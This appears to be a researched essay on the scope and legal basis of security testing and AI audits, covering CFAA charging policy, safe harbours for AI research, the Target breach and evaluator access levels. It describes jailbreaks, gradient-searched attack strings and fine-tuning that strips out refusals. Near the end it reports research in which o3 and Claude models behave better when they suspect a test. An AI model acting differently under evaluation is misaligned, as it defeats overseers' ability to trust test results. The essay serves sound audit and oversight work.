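These promises have the same limit as Tarn's signature. A company can waive its own objections, but it cannot authorise tests on someone else's server, and under HackerOne's rules a safe harbour does not add any system to a programme's scope. A safe harbour also cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

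In May 2022, the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. The policy is in *9-48.000*, the part of the department's manual for prosecutors that deals with the CFAA. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results primarily to make that class of devices or services safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify.

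The policy also restricts charges against people who are not researchers at all:

- Prosecutors will not charge somebody with unauthorised access unless that person knew the facts that made it unauthorised. A tester who attacked a hospital's server because the client had listed the wrong address would probably be safe from a federal charge.
- Breaking a public website's terms of service is not enough. The manual's example is a user who embellishes an online dating profile against the site's rules.
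- Getting into another user's account can be enough, if the defendant had permission to use only his or her own.
- Once an owner sends a clear written demand to stop, and the recipient understands it, prosecutors will treat further access as unauthorised.

The policy leaves large gaps. It is internal guidance, so defendants cannot enforce it in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that a company can still bring a civil suit under the CFAA. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called for Congress or the courts to narrow the CFAA itself in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022). It also objected that the policy does nothing about state anti-hacking laws, some of which are broader than the federal one. The policy would not have helped the testers in Adel, who were charged under Iowa law.

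### When the terms forbid the test

A penetration tester can usually do without the forbidden methods. Tarn's tester doesn't need to flood the booking site to learn whether one customer can read another's deliveries. But in AI evaluation, the behaviour that a developer's terms forbid is often the behaviour under test. An evaluator has to ask a model to write hate speech or help with a fraud to find out whether it will.

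The developer can easily solve this for an evaluator it has hired. It controls the model and can waive its own terms in the contract, much as NIST's rules of engagement authorise acts that an organisation's policies usually prohibit. The problem remains for independent researchers with ordinary accounts.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of seven AI companies. It found that the terms for popular systems banned much of the work outsiders had been doing to find flaws, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). Several companies had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as getting into somebody else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

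Researchers worried about lawsuits, but they more commonly lost their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, the image-generation company, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, while he worked on what he and a colleague called its "visual plagiarism problem". Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. The team found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

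A researcher who loses an account also loses the means to do other work on the same model. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers respond by choosing tamer subjects or by sharing results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it is skewed. But it leaves out people who were too worried to start, so it could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it.

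The 2022 charging policy helps these researchers somewhat. If breaking a public website's terms is not enough for a federal charge, jailbreaking a chatbot through one's own account should not be either. But a researcher who returns under another name after a written ban is in a much weaker legal position, because the developer has expressly withdrawn its permission. It is also unclear how much AI research counts as "security" research. Getting a model to produce racist text, for example, exposes a flaw that may not be a security flaw. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

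Researchers can test some models without an account. Meta released its Llama models as files that anyone could download, so researchers could test them on their own machines and Meta had no account to close. Longpre and colleagues cite this as one reason so much independent testing had used Llama. But researchers then end up studying the models that are easiest to get permission for, which may not be the ones most people use.

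The rule about suppliers also applies to AI systems. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on a model rented from a developer. The bank can invite researchers to attack the chatbot, but its invitation does not bind the developer, whose own terms may forbid the same prompts. The researcher needs permission from both, just as Tarn's tester would also need the mail provider's permission.

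### A safe harbour for AI research

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. The legal safe harbour would commit a developer not to sue good-faith researchers, to treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, and to waive any terms that prohibited it. The technical safe harbour would commit the developer to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and to restore any it suspended wrongly. Researchers would have to stay within the published scope, report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

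More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support that month. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) then took the case to the US government, pointing out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet research on AI safety.

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues still found the boundaries ambiguous. The next year, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discussed such a safe harbour as a counterpart to the one that outside security testers have.

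In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers whom third parties pursue over authorised work. The safe harbour covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs as well as security holes, but only in AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. Unlike HackerOne's older safe harbour, it applies only if a customer opts in. The launch announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but this does not mean that Anthropic has adopted the safe harbour.

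The leading developers have generally preferred to keep control of outside testing. CyberScoop reported the same month that OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and commissions their work itself, and that some may take part for only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers people who test its information systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and asks them to do only the minimum needed to prove that it exists. That limit suits testing a login page for a security flaw better than studying how often a model gives harmful advice, which may take thousands of attempts.

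Lawmakers have done more to make developers hire evaluators than to protect testers whom developers haven't hired. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois now requires large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a safe harbour. Its signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent external evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure procedure.

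Charnock and colleagues study evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's. Such evaluators have a contract, but they may still come across secrets unrelated to their assignment. The paper recommends settling legal protections, a safe harbour, access rights and rules on handling information before the work starts. It also suggests logging what evaluators do, partly to catch anyone who strays beyond the agreed review. The log could also help an evaluator falsely accused of doing so.

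### Misuse and liability

Anyone can claim to be a researcher. A person who wants instructions for making a weapon could say that he was only testing whether the model would provide them.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, which a court could examine afterwards. Anyone who broke the law, harmed users or ignored the disclosure rules would not qualify. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, since a promise not to sue careful researchers would not protect a criminal. It is less convincing for accounts, because a developer's filter has to allow or block a request when it arrives, and a later judgment cannot take back instructions the model has already given.

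The technical safe harbour could therefore take two forms. In one, universities or other trusted organisations vet researchers in advance and give them access through keys that the developer can trace, and each organisation is responsible for misuse by its own people. In the other, developers keep their usual controls but offer an independent appeal after a suspension. Advance vetting deals better with the weapon-maker, but Longpre and colleagues concede that a developer might accept only a few partners or exclude its critics. Appeals are open to everyone, but a researcher may lose weeks of work waiting for a decision.

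The other worry is a liability gap, where someone is harmed and nobody has to pay. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to adopt targeted safe harbours that avoid such a gap, and would protect auditors only if they comply with established best practices. The risk of a gap depends on who grants the protection. A company's promise gives up only the company's own claims, so a customer whose data an evaluator leaked could still sue. A statute could take away the customer's claim too, so it needs tighter conditions. The same question about third parties' claims arises, with higher stakes, when an AI agent under test reaches a system that nobody authorised it to access.

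A company also cannot authorise a test that the law forbids. In some countries it is illegal to generate certain images for any purpose, so a researcher who tests whether an image model will produce them may commit an offence even if the developer consents. Longpre and colleagues ask governments for clear guidelines on such tests and, where appropriate, a safe harbour in criminal law.

Every condition also makes the protection less certain for honest researchers, who may not learn until afterwards whether they met it. HackerOne advises them to ask about borderline conduct before they try it. That helps only if someone answers, and Longpre and colleagues heard that researchers without connections at a company might get no reply even to a formal application for access.

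## What can a narrow scope hide?

A penetration tester stays within scope to avoid attacking somebody who never agreed to the test. In a compliance audit, the company has another reason to keep the scope small, because each system it leaves out makes the audit cheaper and easier to pass. This is often reasonable, since a shop can show that it protects card numbers without paying an auditor to inspect its staff rota. But a customer who sees the certificate may assume it covers the whole company.

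### How audit schemes draw the boundary

For companies that handle payment cards, the scope depends on where the card data goes. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, applies to the "cardholder data environment", meaning the people, processes and machines that store, process or transmit card data, and any machine with unrestricted access to those machines. It also applies to anything else that could affect the data's security, such as the server that checks staff passwords. In a flat network, which has no barriers between its parts, every machine is in scope.

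A company can shrink the scope through segmentation, which means putting barriers such as firewalls between the machines that handle card data and the rest. Suppose Tarn Freight took card payments through a server on its office network, with no barrier between it and the other machines. All 240 laptops and the old conveyor controllers would be in scope. If Tarn put a firewall around the payment server, the assessor could leave most of them out. The standard does not require segmentation but strongly recommends it, because it can reduce the cost of the assessment and the risk to the data.

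A company may leave a machine out of scope only if an attacker who took it over would still be unable to affect the security of the card data. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) advises companies to assume that everything is in scope until they have verified otherwise. Companies must also commission a penetration test of the barriers at least once a year. *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) warns that cloud computing makes the barriers harder to maintain because the network keeps changing.

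A SOC 2 report gives an independent auditor's opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters, such as confidentiality. The company's management sets the scope by writing a description of the system to be examined. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), this is generally one or more systems that provide a service, rather than the whole organisation. Management can also leave subcontractors' controls out of the description and the tests, which auditors call the carve-out method. Schellman, an audit firm, gives data-centre hosts as an example of companies that its clients can carve out. A related examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, generally covers the whole organisation and holds management responsible for every control, including those that other companies operate.

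OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) reports audit scope by product. It lists eight enterprise products against SOC 2 and two international standards. Six are in scope for all three, while ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence are in scope for two. A customer can learn from the list that auditors assessed the controls over Codex, OpenAI's assistant for code and other work, but nothing about a model that OpenAI uses only in its own research, because every row is a product. A blank space can mean either that a product is out of scope or that the standard doesn't apply to it, and the list doesn't show which.

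One of those standards is ISO 27001, which covers how an organisation manages information security. Its certificates carry a scope statement. ISOQAR's *How to determine the scope of your ISO 27001 certification* explains that the scope defines how far the management system extends, what it leaves out and why. Companies have a lot of freedom in setting it. *Key scoping factors when pursuing ISO 27001 cert*, by Coalfire, the firm that employed the two testers in Iowa, notes that the standard does not even require a company to include its headquarters. Some companies choose a wide scope anyway. One consultancy's entry in BSI's public register, *Check company, site and product certificates*, covers the advice it sells and its internal services, including finance and customer service.

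Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Each evaluation covers a "target of evaluation", which Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* defines as the set of software, firmware or hardware under evaluation. This can be the whole product or only parts of it, so a buyer has to check whether a product's certificate covers the features they plan to use.

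### The Target breach

On 19 December 2013 the US retail chain Target confirmed that thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million payment cards. That September, an assessor had certified the company as compliant with PCI DSS.

The Senate Commerce Committee's staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from public sources. The thieves first stole a login from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor. Fazio used the login for billing, submitting contracts and managing projects, and it probably gave access to Target's billing system for outside suppliers. The thieves reportedly entered Target's network on 12 November. By the end of the month they had infected most of its tills with software that copied card details from their memory.

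The certificate covered only part of the network. The retailer told investors that the assessor had approved "the portion of our network that handles payment card information". According to the committee's staff, the billing system was not technically related to the tills. PCI DSS required a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, for remote access to payment networks. A former manager said that the retailer rarely asked low-level contractors for one. So the thieves seem to have entered where the company did not apply a protection that the standard required for payment networks.

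Public reports do not explain how the attackers got from the billing system to the tills. The best evidence comes from a test that the retailer commissioned from Verizon days after the breach. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained the confidential results, but the retailer would neither confirm nor deny that they were authentic. Verizon's testers, working from inside the network, found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the tills. They reached the tills in one shop after taking over a deli scale in another.

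If Verizon was right that the network was flat, the standard's own rule would have put all of it in scope. In that case the boundary was in the wrong place, which is worse than being narrow. Either the assessor accepted barriers that did not work, or somebody weakened the barriers between September and December. The public record does not show which. The retailer's security software also raised alerts when the thieves installed their programs, but the staff did not act on them, and putting the billing system in scope would not have changed that.

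In February 2014 Verizon also attacked the retailer's systems from the internet, and this time could not take control of any of them. The retailer had been making repairs since the earlier test, but the two tests also started from different places. An executive who read only about the February test would have thought the company was in good shape and learned nothing about what an intruder could do with a contractor's login.

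The retailer was not unusual. Digital Transactions, a payments-industry publication, noted at the time that a growing list of retailers and payment processors had passed their yearly inspection and then reported a breach within a year. The PCI Security Standards Council says attackers commonly enter through a system that the company considered out of scope, then work their way towards the card data. In some cases, the boundary had been wrong from the start. In the Council's *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, Troy Leach, then its chief technology officer, said investigators kept finding companies that had not known the breached machines held card data.

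### What counts as a target in AI

Tarn Freight could write its main target as a single address, but nobody can list everything a language model might do. A model reads text as tokens, each a short word or part of a word. If it recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 100,000 to the power of 20, or 10 to the power of 100, possible prompts just 20 tokens long. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and real prompts can run to thousands of tokens, so an evaluator can only try a sample.

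This difference between networks and models is easy to exaggerate. An address identifies a server without listing its flaws, and nobody can list every flaw in a server or a model. A model is a file, which its developer can identify as exactly as Tarn identified its booking site. But the booking site exists to book deliveries, so Tarn's managers could work out in one meeting what would hurt the business. A general-purpose model has no such limited job, so the parties have to decide which kinds of harm to look for, and the scope has to name both the model and those harms.

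Brundage and colleagues propose four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse; behaviour that neither the developer nor the users intended; theft of or tampering with models and data; and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The list covered all of them except those that involved no frontier system or caused no very significant harm. This check is useful, but it can't show whether the list covers harms that have not happened yet. The researchers deliberately leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

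The parties also have to decide what the evaluator will examine. One of the four main candidates is a checkpoint, a version of a model saved at a particular point in its training.

| Target | What an evaluator can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint | What this version of the model can do, with safeguards off if the developer agrees | Whether customers get this version, and with what safeguards |
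| A deployed system | How the product responds as currently set up | What the model would do without its safeguards; anything the developer has not released |
| An internal deployment | What the developer's own staff and software can do with a model | How the public product behaves |
| The company | How the developer makes decisions, protects its models and handles incidents | The detailed behaviour of each model, unless the audit also tests it |

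Some developers may use their models almost entirely internally. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritize releasing products. An auditor who examined only public products would have little to audit there, however capable the company's models were.

An audit of a deployed AI system has to define where that system begins and ends. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that such systems usually contain several models, within a chain that runs from data collection to the decisions people make with the output. The paper also raises the case of a system that causes serious harm because somebody used it incorrectly. An auditor who had agreed to check only whether the system complied with the rules under reasonable use could still pass it.

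### Four ways to be right about a part and wrong about the whole

Researchers who study fairness in automated decisions encountered this problem earlier. In 2019, Selbst and colleagues described five "abstraction traps" that people fall into when they treat fairness as a property of an isolated technical component. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites that work and uses the agency's operational data to measure how much an evaluation of the model alone would miss.

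Brundage and colleagues describe four "abstraction errors", which are the equivalent for AI developers. An invented developer called Larkfield, which sells a chat assistant, can illustrate all four.

A narrow scope can hide models that differ from the one tested. Evaluators test Larkfield's assistant for three weeks and find that it reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. But Larkfield also has a more capable model that only its engineers use and that has access to the company's code, and a version for a government customer with fewer safeguards. The finding is true of the assistant, but an investor would be wrong to take it as a finding about Larkfield as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness" and note that developers commonly have many versions at once, including previews for business partners and models adapted for particular customers.

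**The changed configuration.** A month later the assistant still runs on the same model, but Larkfield has given it a web browser and relaxed a filter that was blocking too many innocent questions about chemistry. The evaluators' report names the right model but describes a product that no longer exists. The same error can occur from the start if the evaluators test a trial copy whose settings differ from the ones customers get. Some developers also send requests to different models depending on the user or the time of day, so a finding can be out of date for some customers but not others.

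**Safe parts in an unsafe whole.** Larkfield's model refuses to plan a fraud against a company. But in separate conversations it will list the company's suppliers, write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice and design a payment page, which are all ordinary requests. A person could combine the results to commit the fraud, and so could an AI agent, which uses a model to carry out long series of actions with software tools. An evaluator who graded one answer at a time would miss this risk. Testing the model alone can also exaggerate the danger of the product, because strong controls may prevent a model with worrying abilities from doing much harm.

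A test limited to the product can miss poorly guarded model weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Customers reach Larkfield's model through a carefully built interface with logins, usage limits and monitoring, but the weights sit on a research server with an old password. A thief who copied them could run the model without any of Larkfield's safeguards, and the evaluators' work on those safeguards would no longer matter. As with the retailer, one part of the business would have been approved while there was an easier way in elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen. Losing research secrets is not the same as losing a model's weights, but these thefts suggest that the worry is realistic.

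### Is the company the right unit?

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover the whole company because of these errors. They would include its computing hardware, because a developer that can't account for how it used its computers may have trained or run a model that the auditors don't know about.

The four errors show that testing a part cannot support a conclusion about the company, but a conclusion about the part can still be useful. A bank choosing a chatbot mainly wants to know whether that chatbot will reveal customers' details, and it could not learn this from a favourable report on the developer's safety culture.

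Auditing a whole company is also expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a limited audit of one system costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that an audit lasting months that also covers company practices costs $1 million or more. The most thorough audits could cost several million dollars a year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds a similar trade-off for companies that audit themselves. Reviewing models, systems and governance together is the most resilient approach, because controls in one layer can catch a failure in another, but it costs the most in total. For a large company, cost is not a very strong objection, because a breach can cost far more. Target had reported $248 million in costs from its breach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data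 Breaches*. A small developer might reasonably give the cost of an audit more weight.

More money also would not immediately produce more auditors. Auditing a whole developer requires people who understand model evaluation, information security, governance and, for some risks, biology. Many of the best-qualified experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other team members hold them if they disclose it, because excluding every shareholder could leave too few people. They also suggest training academics. Until there are more auditors, requiring every company to be audited as a whole would probably produce some shallow audits, which could be worse than thorough audits of single systems because people would expect more from them.

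It is also unclear what it would mean for a company to pass. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) contrasts AI auditing with financial, healthcare and software auditing, which have established tools and measures. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Without such criteria, two auditors could read the same minutes of Larkfield's safety meetings and disagree about whether its managers take risk seriously. Audits can fail even when criteria are established. Financial auditors examine whole companies under detailed standards, but they still failed at Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after accounting scandals.

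Narrow tests are easier to repeat. An evaluator can put the same 500 questions to the March and June versions of a model and see what changed, and a second evaluator can repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues want all audits to be reproducible, and suggest that auditors record their questions and criteria for success before they see any results. This is much easier with a fixed set of questions than with a judgement about a company's culture. But a developer can train its model to do well on a fixed set, so Brundage and colleagues ask developers not to look at the test questions, keep them or train on them without the auditors' consent.

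Defenders of narrow audits can therefore reply that these are sound if the auditors state the audits' limits and the results expire. Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They allow individual audits to concentrate on one area, but want each report to list what the auditors left out and why. The reason matters because a reader should be much more suspicious if the company refused the auditors access than if the auditors ran out of money.

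But stated limits tend to get lost. Target's filing to investors mentioned only the part of the network that handled card data, but its finance chief, John Mulligan, had earlier told a Senate committee that "our systems were certified as compliant", as Digital Transactions reported. OpenAI says on its *Trust Portal* that "our products are covered" in its SOC 2 report, but visitors have to open the separate product list to find out which ones. Putting the limits in the same sentence as the finding helps. Brundage and colleagues do this in their sample conclusion for a short audit, which gives the three-week duration and the type of access before the result. A company could still leave those words out, but it would then be misquoting the auditor.

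The auditors also need to know what they are leaving out, so they have to look at the whole company, at least briefly. In a PCI DSS assessment, everything starts in scope and exclusions have to be justified. An AI audit could begin similarly, with a list of the developer's models, who can use each one, where the weights are and who can change the filters. The list would cost far less than a full audit of the company. If Larkfield filled it in honestly, it would reveal the engineers' private model and the research server with the old password, and the auditors could then test one product without implying anything about the rest. The list would not catch a developer that hid a model, which is one reason for deeper, more expensive audits.

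### When a finding should expire

Most compliance schemes set expiry by the calendar. Under Common Criteria's *Certificate Validity* (2021), certificates expire after five years by default unless a reassessment extends them. SOC 2 reports cover a past period, such as July 2025 to June 2026 in OpenAI's latest report. A fixed date is simple, but it can encourage companies to relax until the next one. After the Target breach, eWeek's *Target Breach Underscores Need to Monitor Third-Party Network Access* quoted Verizon's complaint that many organisations treated card security as "a single annual event". Verizon found that only 11.1% of companies met all 12 requirements of the card security standard.

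Testing on a fixed schedule suits AI products even less, since a developer can change a product the day after a test. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, companies frequently updated their systems without giving outside evaluators access to reassess them. They propose that each finding list the model version, safety settings and type of deployment it depends on, and that its status drop automatically when any of these changes materially. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and again after a new release or serious incident. Automated tools would monitor the product's behaviour between reviews.

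It is hard to decide which changes are material. If every edit to a prompt cancelled a finding, the finding could expire before anybody read it, but counting only a new model would miss Larkfield's web browser and relaxed filter. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on this yet. For certified products that change, Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out how to analyse the impact of the change.

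Evaluators could adapt the PCI DSS test for excluding a machine by asking whether a change could affect the finding, however small the change looks. Correcting a spelling mistake in the assistant's instructions almost certainly would not make it more willing to help with cyberattacks. Relaxing a filter might, so the evaluators should repeat some of their original questions, which is quick if the test was narrow. Adding a web browser also calls for new questions, because the original ones did not cover anything the assistant could do with a browser.

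## How much access does an evaluator need?

An evaluator with only a customer's access can test whether relaxing a filter has made a chat assistant more dangerous by repeating the questions asked before the change. Finding out what the model would do with no filter requires access that customers don't have. Developers hesitate to grant this access because someone who can switch off the safeguards or see inside the model has much of what a thief would want.

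### Access in a penetration test

A white-box tester typically starts with inside information that includes source code, configuration details and logins, according to the security firm NCC Group. A black-box tester gets none of these. A grey-box tester might get an ordinary user's login, a position that Hitachi Cyber's *Black Box vs White Box vs Grey Box* compares to that of an attacker who has already stolen a password.

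A black-box test begins with reconnaissance, where the tester works out what the client owns and how it fits together. Packt's *Penetration Testing methodology* notes that this usually makes the job longer. PTES suggests asking the client for flaws it has already documented, so that testers don't spend time finding them again. It adds that a full or partial white-box test may give the client more value, unless compliance rules require a black-box test. Tarn Freight saved two days on its booking site by giving testers information in advance.

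The length of the test matters too. PTES's *Intelligence Gathering* describes tests of two or three months in which the testers study each core business unit and its staff. In a short "crystal-box" (white-box) test of one web application, the testers may not need to research the chief executive's finances.

NCC Group recalls that most clients chose black-box tests, even though everyone agreed in theory that a defender should assume a knowledgeable attacker. It suggests that clients chose them because they seemed to give a more realistic estimate of the chance of a break-in. That is a good reason if the client wants to know how far a stranger would get in two weeks, but a poor one if the client wants to know which flaws exist, since a real attacker can take longer.

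### The same words applied to a model

In network testing, access mostly means what the tester knows. In AI evaluation, it also includes what the evaluator can do to the model, such as reading its internal workings or training it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the security terms and adds "outside-the-box" access, or information about how the developer built and deployed the model. Other schemes usually combine this with white-box access.

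| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers only | Does the product give harmful answers to these prompts? | Whether other prompts would work; whether a refusal came from the model or a filter |
| Grey-box | Token probabilities, several versions of the model, safeguards switched off | How likely is a rare harmful answer? What could the model do if someone got past the filter? | What inside the model produces the behaviour |
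| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, unrestricted further training | Does the model still have dangerous knowledge that safety training taught it not to show? | Whether the company is careful; whether it has other models |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, records, internal test results, staff interviews | Where did a flaw come from? Did managers follow their own rules? | How the model responds to situations that nobody at the company tested |

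Activations are the numbers a network computes while turning a prompt into an answer. Gradients show how a small change to the input or the weights would affect the result, so an attacker can use them to search for a prompt that makes the model fail.

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token it might use. A customer sees only the token the model picks. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to a dangerous yes-or-no question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asked 500 times would have a 61% chance of never seeing a "yes" (0.999 to the power of 500), and would need about 3,000 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. An evaluator who could see the token probabilities would find the 0.1% after asking once. Longer answers are harder to assess this way, because a model can phrase the same dangerous advice in many ways.

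Papers define the levels of access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts a model with its safeguards switched off as black-box access, since the evaluator still only sends prompts. It puts fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) mostly under grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues put it under white-box. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities, in a level of audit that they otherwise describe as black-box. A contract for "grey-box access" could therefore give an evaluator a great deal or very little, so it should list each kind of access the evaluator will get.

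Charnock and colleagues also distinguish access to the model from information about it and time to test it. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but they report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they seldom have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time, because evaluators who can see token probabilities need fewer attempts to get a reliable answer. Extra documents help less, since evaluators may not have time to read them in a week.

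### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that black-box tests can reveal a model's failures but can't rule them out, since evaluators can try only a sample of the possible prompts. They point to several techniques that would help evaluators.

White-box access lets an evaluator attack the model using gradients. A search guided by gradients can find strings of apparent gibberish that people writing jailbreaks by hand, who tend to write sentences, wouldn't think to try. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from running such a search on an openly available model and then trying the result on the closed one. Attackers can therefore get some of the benefit of white-box access without having it, and an evaluator limited to handwritten prompts would underestimate what they can do.

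Fine-tuning can uncover abilities that a model has learned not to show. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo this training. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can find out what a thief could do with it, or what a customer could do if the developer allows fine-tuning.

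The paper's best example is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An evaluator wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit the user's politics. With black-box access, the evaluator can compare answers given to self-described conservatives and liberals, but those examples may not be typical. With access to activations, the evaluator can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier did no better than chance, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics, though a better classifier might still detect them. The researchers concede that such tools are imperfect.

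*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing, which it treats as the necessary minimum for an informative audit. It points out that AI systems suit such tests because anyone can query them repeatedly, and that black-box access avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

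The last claim is weaker now that some models can recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its case on this "evaluation awareness", the ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently. Apollo specialises in testing models for deception, and wrote the paper with AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works. Evaluators now have to treat a model a little like the staff in a security test, who, unlike a server, may behave better when they know they are being tested. Some clients commission covert security tests for this reason.

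Some of the evidence comes from Apollo's work with OpenAI on o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, meaning hidden misbehaviour. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This experiment required editing the model's reasoning partway through, which an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot do. Editing might itself disturb the model, but the two edits changed the rate in opposite directions, as expected if o3 behaves better when it believes it is being tested.

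Reading a model's reasoning is not enough either, because the model may suspect a test without saying so. When Anthropic examined the internal state of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned the possibility of a test in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

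Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. This claim is stronger than its figures support, since they show a large effect in one experiment and awareness in a minority of cases. Apollo also has an interest in the answer, because it would be among those given access. But it is hard to refuse its more modest demand that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff used to test a model, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Otherwise, outsiders would be checking the developer's conclusions with weaker tools than the developer used to reach them.

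At the start of 2026, evaluators had far less access than this. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on any closed model. Developers had sometimes allowed fine-tuning or shown token probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic had let British and American government testers examine several versions of their safeguards. Access widened during the year. METR, a non-profit that tests how far AI models can act on their own, reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them.

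### Four levels of assurance

More access does not automatically justify more confidence. An auditor with complete access to one model could still be wrong about the company, through the same abstraction errors that affected Larkfield. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) therefore grade audits by how much readers can rely on the conclusion. The auditor needs time and access to reach each level.

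| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of one system, logits, filters on or off, selected documents | Obvious dangers and failures of safeguards | The auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Carelessness, and favourable results picked from many, in the areas examined | Undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud |
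| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

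The largest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the lower two levels, auditors may find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. Penetration testers seldom have to worry about fraud, because a client that commissions a test usually wants them to find its flaws. An AI developer, however, may want a favourable report for its investors or regulators, much as a retailer may want a certificate.

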